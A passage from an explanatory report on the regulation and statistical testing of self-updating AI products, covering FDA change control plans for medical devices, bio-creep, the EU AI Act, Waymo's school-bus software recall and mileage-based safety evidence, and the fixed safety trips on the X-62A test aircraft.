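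Minor changes also fall outside the advance approval, because they would not have needed a submission anyway. The manufacturer records them under its quality system.

Automatic updates are eligible for advance approval under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). The guidance includes devices whose software changes its own model, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The manufacturer would still need to specify the changes and the release test beforehand, and the software would have to run that test itself. In practice, marketed devices are generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes a system for governing medical AI after release.

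Under the guidance, manufacturers may also make site-specific updates, and should state whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients. Local tuning could help a hospital with unusual scanners or patients, but it leaves much less evidence for each version. If a hospital has 40 patients with a confirmed disease and its version finds 36 of them, the observed sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. A manufacturer could not tell from those patients whether local tuning had lowered sensitivity by a few percentage points.

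### How ten acceptable updates add up

Even a national test set may not protect patients if the release test compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose the original device finds 900 of every 1,000 patients with a disease, and the test allows each update to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity. If ten updates each lose the full point, sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Every update passes, but the device now misses 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100.

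Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to software updates. They treat a new version as acceptable if none of its performance measures falls by more than a margin ε and at least one improves:

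new measure ≥ old measure − ε, for every measure

new measure > old measure, for at least one measure

A series of trade-offs can meet the second condition and still make the device worse. Suppose ε is 5 points, and sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, giving 77.5% and 81.25%. The next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, leaving both at 78.75%. Each update was acceptable, but the device is now worse on both measures than it was at the start.

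Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 time points and repeated the simulation 50 times. Each test used newly collected patient data, which started at 200 observations and grew over time. In a second simulation, of 100 time points, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

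| Release policy | Gradual decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, a policy that compared each update only with the version in use approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. The strictest policy approved about one update, and sensitivity fell by one point.

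These simulations were designed to provoke bio-creep, so they don't show how often it happens in hospitals. But Feng and colleagues describe plausible ways it could start. A manufacturer might simplify a device to make it cheaper, or repeatedly fit new versions too closely to the training data.

### Comparison with earlier versions

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original. In the one-point example, no version could then fall below 89% unless the test result was inaccurate.

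Comparing updates only with the original device protects its original performance but not later gains. If a device improves from 90% to 95%, an update that takes it back to 89% would still pass. That explains the poor result in the rise-and-fall simulation, where this comparison approved about 42 updates, many of which made the device worse. Comparing with every approved version raises the minimum as the device improves, so a device that had reached 95% could not fall below 94%.

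Using more comparisons does not have to increase the chance of approving a bad update. Feng and colleagues compare a new version with the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stop as soon as it fails a comparison. A bad update is approved only if it passes every comparison, including one it should fail. So if each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad update, the chance that the update passes them all is at most 5%.

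Fibresolve's plan leaves some doubt about which earlier version each update will be compared with. The FDA's summary refers to "the prior version", while Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues refer to the originally authorised one. These were the same for version 2 but will differ for version 3, although a fixed threshold of 30% would still set a minimum.

The FDA also restricts which version of another manufacturer's device a company can use as the comparison in a 510(k) submission. If that device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. If updates make the device worse, they therefore cannot lower the standard for the company's product.

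### An error budget for repeated tests

Even if a manufacturer compares each update with the right version, running many tests increases the chance that a bad update passes. Suppose ten bad updates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the manufacturer instead divides a total error limit of 5% equally among the ten tests, each has a limit of 0.5%, and the chance of approving any bad update is at most 5%.

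A budget of this kind eventually runs out, so Feng and colleagues control errors within a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in a window of 15 time points, and each test's share of the budget became available again once the test left the window. A second scheme gives the manufacturer more budget whenever a version proves superior to an earlier benchmark, so a manufacturer cannot gain budget simply by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

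However, stricter tests need more patients. Suppose two equally good versions give different answers for 4% of patients with the disease. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version has lost less than one point of sensitivity, a manufacturer would need about 2,500 patients with the disease if the statistical test has a 5% error rate, and about 4,700 if it has a 0.5% error rate. Most manufacturers will struggle to find that many for an uncommon disease such as IPF, which helps explain Imvaria's 10-point margin.

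Strict tests can also delay good updates. In one simulation, a developer retrained a model as data accumulated, so most updates were improvements. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the strictest policy and 92.2% when every update went straight into use, although both ended at about 95%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without a substantial loss of useful updates, but in this case patients would have spent a long time with an inferior version. The researchers suggest that experts could fully review the model every couple of years and leave updates in between to an automatic test.

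Their guarantees also depend on a fairly stable population. When the ranking of versions changed over time, bad updates could look good on recent data. In that case, final sensitivity under the error-budget policy was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier protection holds only if the data distribution stays the same. This is a problem because changes in patients or equipment are a major reason to update a device.

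### When the device affects its own labels

All these tests need a correct diagnosis, or label, for each patient, and labels can take months or years to arrive. Feng and colleagues discuss GRAIL's blood test for cancer, whose label is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If GRAIL updated the test every month, it would release about 30 versions before it had complete labels for its first patients. For the 300 patients in Fibresolve's test set, with and without IPF, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, long enough for about seven monthly updates.

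The device itself can also cause wrong labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the device flags 200 of those 300, with no false alarms. Its true sensitivity is 67%. Doctors investigate the flagged patients more thoroughly than the others, so they confirm all 200 flagged cases but find only 20 of the 100 the device missed. The device flagged 200 of the 220 recorded cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 91%. The other 80 patients enter the next training set as examples of people without the disease. A better version that detected them would seem to raise 80 false alarms and might fail the release test.

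Treatment can cause the opposite error. Suppose hospital software correctly warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 60 of them. The records then contain 60 warnings with no deterioration, so a new version trained on these records may learn not to warn about similar patients. Doctors might then treat those patients too late. The device's warnings have changed D(k), the data for its next update, much as drivers' complaints did for the example car brake.

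To find missed diagnoses, a manufacturer can have specialists examine a random sample of patients, including unflagged ones, without seeing the device's output. In the example, 80 randomly chosen unflagged patients would include about 10 with the disease, while the ordinary records would show about two. The treatment problem is harder, because nobody knows what would have happened to the 60 patients without treatment. The manufacturer would at least need to record which warnings doctors saw and how they responded, and might compare the results with those from similar hospitals that do not use the device.

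An advantage of Fibresolve's old test set is that doctors made the diagnoses between 2005 and 2018, before the device could have influenced them. Newer scans would better represent current equipment, but some of the diagnoses might partly reflect Fibresolve's output.

### The European Union's rules

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses this kind of feedback in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article does not set a test or a maximum acceptable bias.

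Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which is the EU's check that a product meets its legal requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

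This resembles a US change control plan, but comes with less guidance on what to write. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. It is debatable whether a model "continues to learn" if it stays frozen in hospitals and its maker retrains it once a year. The answer may matter little for approval, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. It matters more for Article 15(4), since a frozen model retrained on its own patients' records can suffer from the same feedback.

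These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's report that month, it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for significant changes. A planned update could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need a new assessment under device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The proposed reform would add change control plans to device law, but these would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies.

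### How many devices have plans, and who monitors them

Few manufacturers use the US system so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

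*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, reports 170 devices with plans across all medical specialties. That figure appears to include devices without AI, so it does not show that the number of AI devices with plans has quadrupled. The preprint identified 34 AI radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database did not match the device summary.

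The public documents contain more about planned changes than about monitoring. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of plans reported a list of modifications and 83% a protocol, while 74% described how the manufacturer would notify users. Most of those notifications relied on changes to labels or instructions, and only a third used a message in the device's interface. In the radiology preprint, none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but hospitals cannot check them.

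Recalls provide some evidence of problems after release. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls may be due more to weak testing before release than to later changes in patients or equipment.

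A slow decline in a device's performance is much less likely to lead to a recall. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual degradation because such degradation is not a reportable event. If a device's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss twice as many patients with the condition, but each missed case would look like the errors that doctors already expected. To detect the decline, someone would have to collect reliable diagnoses and calculate how often the device missed the condition.

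The FDA sometimes requires this for individual devices, as it did with Fibresolve's study of modern scans. It has also proposed broader guidance. *From Bench to Bedside* describes a 2025 draft that discusses plans for detecting data drift and responding to safety problems in use. In February 2026, the FDA still listed the final version among the guidance it intended to publish.

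## Driverless cars: retraining between releases

Driverless taxis change much more often than aircraft or medical devices, and in the United States no federal authority approves each change before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. The company that retrains the software therefore also designs and runs most of the release tests. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published an outline of its release testing, and a fault in one of its 2025 releases gives some evidence of how well that testing works.

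### A learning loop that runs through a company

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner and an outer learning loop. The inner loop runs entirely in simulation, where the driving software practises and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts with real journeys. Together with Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the account gives roughly these steps:

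1. The cars record their journeys. An AI evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving, and riders and local communities also report problems.
2. Automatic labelling software categorises the relevant recordings, while engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.
3. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and retrains its models on them.
4. The new version drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
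5. Waymo's safety framework, which combines measurements with expert judgement, determines whether any unreasonable risk remains.
6. If none does, the new version goes to the fleet.

Waymo once relied mainly on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Waymo regards this as an advantage because the cars encounter situations that arise only when no human is driving. But the decision loop now produces most of the data for its own next update, so its errors can reinforce themselves.

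The Critic is supposed to prevent the driving software from "grading its own homework". However, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, which Waymo calls its Foundation Model. Suppose the driving software misreads a signal once in 1,000 encounters. If the Critic independently overlooks 1% of those errors, one in 100,000 encounters contains an undetected error. If both misread the same signals for the same reason, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000. Reports from people outside the company are valuable partly because those people don't share the model's blind spots.

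### What stays fixed in the car

The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation. As with EASA's converted models, the release test has to cover the version that runs in the vehicle.

The model weights in Waymo's cars appear to be frozen between releases. Waymo does not say this outright, but it describes learning as taking place at the company and improvements as reaching the cars only through releases. The cars are therefore retrained products, like the medical devices with change control plans, except that no authority agrees to a plan for the changes.

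Waymo says that its mapping system, by contrast, updates the maps continuously and that the car uses them as a kind of memory. Since stored memories are part of θ, a map update changes the decision loop even if every weight stays the same. A map error that misplaces a stop line by two metres could matter more than many small changes to the weights.

Each car also has a runtime gate, which Waymo calls an onboard validation layer. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The gate is separate from the driving model, but it also uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning, so it needs its own evidence and release tests.

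People decide when to release a version and what to do when it goes wrong. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before deployment and monitoring afterwards to check whether the cars still meet the measures used to approve the release. The school-bus fault tested both the review and the monitoring.

### The school-bus fault

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped correctly but then drove on too early.

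NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to how a software release dated 20 August interacted with existing features. Those features were designed to stop the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore move.

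| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
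| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. After the fix, the car no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus.

Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method came from retraining, new code or both, so the case does not prove that retraining is dangerous. It is still relevant because retraining depends on the release test, and here a changed component passed that test and then combined badly with unchanged features. The new predictions might even have been more accurate on average. As with the example car brake, a reviewer who checked each part separately could have found nothing wrong.

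Monitoring worked reasonably well. Waymo's field monitoring found the first case, which had not led to a citation, and the whole fleet had new software 56 days later. NHTSA started its evaluation after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Bus-mounted cameras in Austin, Texas, provided much of the other evidence. A city without such cameras would have recorded fewer violations even if just as many had occurred.

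### After the fix

Violations continued. By the time of the recall, the Austin school district had documented at least 19 since the start of the school year. The district said in a letter, described by The Robot Report, that five of its incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's total had reached 23 by late January. Schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025, but some of those may have had a different cause because the count starts before the August release.

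One case after the fix had an additional cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

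A test of the driving software alone could miss this failure, because the software's first action was correct and its later action depended on a person. A useful test would include wrong and late answers from assistants, and establish whether the car should ever accept a "No" when its own cameras show a stop arm. If a company used its assistants' answers as training labels, a wrong answer could affect more than one journey.

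On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Even if the fix lowered the rate of incidents, more could have happened after it, because that period lasted almost a year, while the faulty release was in broad use for about two months. The number of journeys may also have changed over that time.

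Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars met school buses and how many violations were recorded. The fix was released together with other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so it is even harder to tell which change helped.

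The query was still open on 20 November. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that NHTSA had closed the original evaluation shortly before opening the query. The safety board's separate investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

### Changing the software or restricting the service

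The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient.

The district was in effect asking for a smaller operational design domain. Waymo would have lost some journeys at busy times, and passengers would probably have been inconvenienced. Some might have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The district had recorded more than 10,000 such violations a year by human drivers, but without the number of encounters this does not show who was safer. A restriction works even if engineers have misunderstood the fault, whereas a software fix depends on a correct diagnosis and on the new release not introducing another problem.

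Waymo has restricted its service in other cases. On 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars reached an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its operations the same day. In November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, and on 19 November it filed a recall for cars that may enter closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day. A second recall that day concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that software update.

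### What a release test would have had to find

Suppose a new version wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in 1,000 encounters. A release test with 300 randomly chosen encounters would have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of showing no failure. The test would need about 3,000 encounters to reduce that chance to 5%.

Simulation can easily provide 3,000 encounters, as long as the simulated buses and traffic behave like real ones. It can also make rare events common. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that starts from a real event, changes how the scene develops, and generates new camera and laser-scanner images to match. If engineers had suspected that the software might classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, they could have tested for it. A version that failed half the time in that situation would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in five tests.

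It is hard to know which situation to test. A change to how the car predicts other road users can affect every feature that uses those predictions, including features written years earlier for another purpose. A sensible release test would therefore list those features and check each one, as well as the intended improvement. It could still miss an interaction between features that nobody thought to test together.

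Staged deployment is another form of release test. If a company first sent a version to 5% of its cars, it would expose fewer people to an unknown fault, but would take 20 times as long as the full fleet to accumulate the same number of encounters. Staged deployment may be practical for detecting a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters. It doesn't help with fatal crashes, because they are so rare that even an entire fleet may not drive enough to measure their rate.

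### How many miles support a claim

Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the same 95% upper bound as for the runway detector:

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A fleet that has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash can therefore claim a rate below about one in 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation's widely cited study *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this calculation to the US death rate of its time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles:

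n = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

One fatal crash during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To show that its cars had fatal crashes at one-tenth of that human rate, a company would need to drive them 2.75 billion miles without a fatal crash.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a record this good would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were worse than the bound. It does not mean that the cars have a 95% chance of being safe enough. The conclusion about a particular car also depends on what we knew about it beforehand.

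By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on the cars' death rate would be about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still above RAND's benchmark. Mileage alone is therefore not yet enough to show that the cars match the human death rate at the time of RAND's study.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. In December 2025, after well over 100 million miles, Waymo claimed more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 20 such crashes in 100 million miles and the driverless cars had two. If the cars were only as safe as the humans, the chance of two or fewer crashes would be less than one in a million. Chance would be a poor explanation, but the comparison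 could still mislead if the human drivers used more dangerous roads or police recorded their crashes differently.

A strong crash record also reveals little about the school-bus fault. None of the violations that Waymo linked to the fault caused a collision, so they would not appear in injury counts. But a car that passes a bus while children are getting off endangers them, even if nobody steps into the road.

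### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 200 million miles come from many software versions. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a fatal crash, 190 million on old versions and 10 million on the newest. The pooled record gives an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, but the newest version's miles alone give a bound of 30, which is 20 times higher.

The difference matters if the newest version has a fault. Suppose that version causes one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the RAND benchmark. It would have an 82% chance of completing its first 2 million miles without a death, and the pooled record would keep improving as it did so. Injury data have the same problem. If human drivers would have two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, a version that was no safer would have about a 14% chance of having none over the same distance.

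Waiting for each version to build up enough evidence would not be practical either. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would need 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles. Waymo's faulty August release was in broad use for about seven weeks before the fix began to reach the cars, long enough to drive about 35 million miles at that rate. A company that froze its software for a year to prove it safe would also have to leave known faults uncorrected.

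One possible defence of pooling is that the runtime gate, a separate safety system built without machine learning, could keep the overall failure rate low and fairly constant while the driving model changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a new driving model gives the gate different errors to catch.

Suppose the old model proposes 1,000 dangerous actions per million miles and the gate stops 99% of them, so 10 get through. A new model proposes only 100, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the gate stops half, so 50 get through. The car now takes five times as many dangerous actions, even though the model proposes a tenth as many. Keeping the gate fixed therefore does not justify carrying the old record forward unless someone shows that the gate works at least as well against the new model's errors.

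A company also cannot rely on a steady trend, because an update can break it, as the August release did for school buses. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate the falling rate at which human test drivers take control. As with medical devices, small declines in performance could add up over successive updates, even if each new version were nearly as good as the last.

### Carrying evidence across a change

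Some of the old evidence should still count, because most of the software, sensors and road conditions may be the same. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use it. The assessor states before the test how likely various failure rates seem, then updates those probabilities with the results. But a full set of starting probabilities contains many assumptions that nobody can justify, and when the data contain no failures, these assumptions can determine the answer.

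Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues extend, asks the assessor for much less. For instance, the assessor might only be θ confident that the failure rate is below an ambitious goal ε. (Here θ is a probability, not the parameters of the decision loop.) The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below the required level p is at least

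θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the least favourable case, all the good possibilities lie exactly at ε and all the bad ones lie just above p, where they are hardest to detect. The table applies the formula to RAND's benchmark, with an ambitious goal set 100 times lower.

| Initial confidence that the car meets the goal | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
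| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Raising initial confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the miles needed by about 200 million. A company that simply felt 90% sure would get the same reduction without making the car any safer, so the assessor needs good reasons for the higher figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence from simulation, from checks on the safety systems, and from how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound.

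The assessor of a new version has to state how its unknown failure rate relates to the old version's, which is also unknown. A natural statement is that the new version is probably no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much earlier evidence such a belief lets the assessor reuse when a car stays the same but its environment changes. In their example, a car has driven through winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer will be no more dangerous because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Under their assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

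More winter evidence also helps less and less, because no amount of winter driving can remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is different. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but the same limit would apply to them. Ten million more miles on the old version would not show whether the new one handles school buses correctly.

Another approach starts from confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites several papers on this approach by Bishop, Strigini and colleagues. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a version has no dangerous fault, and the version then drives n miles without a failure. The chance of a failure in the next n miles is at most about 2.6%, compared with up to 10% without the driving record. The worst case is a fault that causes failures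 rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to produce one soon.

Suppose engineers then change the software, with a 5% chance of introducing a new dangerous fault. If the old faults behave as before, the chance of a failure over the next n miles is at most about 7.6%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the change, so the company would gain more by reducing the 5% than by driving more miles on the old version. It could reduce the 5% by making smaller changes, testing interactions more thoroughly, or isolating the changed component.

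Both approaches depend on an honest estimate of how likely an update is to make things worse. A company can improve that estimate by keeping a record of its past releases. If four of its last 100 updates introduced a serious fault that the release test missed, 4% is a reasonable starting point for a similar update, and a claim of 0.1% would need a good explanation. Published totals of miles and crashes are not enough for this calculation, which needs a breakdown by version and a list of what each version changed.

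### Rules for a changed model

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in the countries that apply it. It requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for managing updates, to identify which software is on which vehicle, and to assess before release whether an update affects systems an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. New weights count as new software, but the regulation does not specify how many tests a retrained network needs.

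UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a much narrower task than driving a taxi through a city, and relies on Regulation 156 for software updates. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Of the two, only the EU rules explicitly relate that baseline to the system's operational design domain. According to the review, it is also unclear how aspects of safety beyond overall accident statistics fit in. This matters for updates because a new version could have fewer total crashes than human drivers while becoming worse around school buses.

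Two other documents deal more directly with the evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case that the developer must maintain as the product changes, and it encourages developers to use evidence from operation. Under this approach, the August release should have prompted Waymo's engineers to ask which parts of the safety argument relied on the old prediction method. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends safety work to training data and monitoring in use. After retraining a model, a developer would have to reconsider whether the new data are suitable and whether the finished car passes its tests.

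Neither document requires an independent authority to approve each release, though a law or contract may add that requirement. In the United States, NHTSA's main tool remains the recall, which is poorly suited to software that is updated often. Waymo had installed its school-bus fix in every affected car before it filed the recall report, so it had no owners left to notify or repairs to schedule. NHTSA did not open an investigation into whether the fix was adequate until almost a year after Waymo finished installing it.

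## The X-62A test aircraft: changing the controller behind a fixed safeguard

Waymo has to establish that each new release drives safely. But on the X-62A, a US Air Force test aircraft, engineers have been able to replace the flying software within hours, because a separate and much older safety system disconnects that software if the aircraft approaches a limit. If a safeguard like this works regardless of which controller it supervises, retraining the controller does not require a new safety argument. A 2026 preprint gives strict mathematical conditions under which this holds.

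The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has flown it for more than two decades, and an upgrade in 2022 allowed AI agents to control it.

### Agents that changed overnight

Machine-learned agents first flew the aircraft from 1 to 16 December 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, shared between two programmes. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, practised dogfighting (air combat within visual range). Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory engaged opponents at longer range. All opponents were simulated. Four developers supplied agents for ACE, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*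 (2023). DARPA found some differences between the flights and the simulations but no major problems.

Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. The Research Laboratory's team could also revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the aircraft the next morning. These updates presumably adjusted existing agents, since *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that training for ACE could take years. The learning loop therefore ran on the ground, and each flight apparently used a frozen model.

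Agents still had to pass tests before flying. Shield AI, one of the four developers, describes three stages in *Autonomy for the World*: simulation, tests on real aircraft hardware, and supervised flight.

In September 2023 an ACE agent flew the X-62A against a piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). DARPA has not disclosed who won because the result is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The same article reports that the agents had learned from "billions" of simulations rather than from records of pilots' engagements.

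Kohler also gives the programme's most widely quoted figure, more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. DefenseScoop (2024) dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. The average of about 4,800 lines per flight shows how quickly the software changed, but it is a poor measure of learning. Retraining can change every weight in a network without altering a line of code, and the total may include ordinary software such as the control laws.

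### Safeguards that stayed the same

The 2022 upgrade did not change the aircraft's "safety trips". The Air Current reports that they date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The F-15's disengagement limits worked similarly, but the X-62A's trips have supervised many different controllers. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called a trip "disconcerting" because the aircraft briefly seems to be in trouble before it recovers. He said every test with the agents had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

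Safety pilots could also disengage an agent themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, though automatic trips may still have occurred. The 21 flights without an accident are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is still about 13% per flight, even if the agent had never changed. The case for letting a new agent fly the next morning rested mainly on the automatic trips and the safety pilots.

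### New sensors and new rules in 2026

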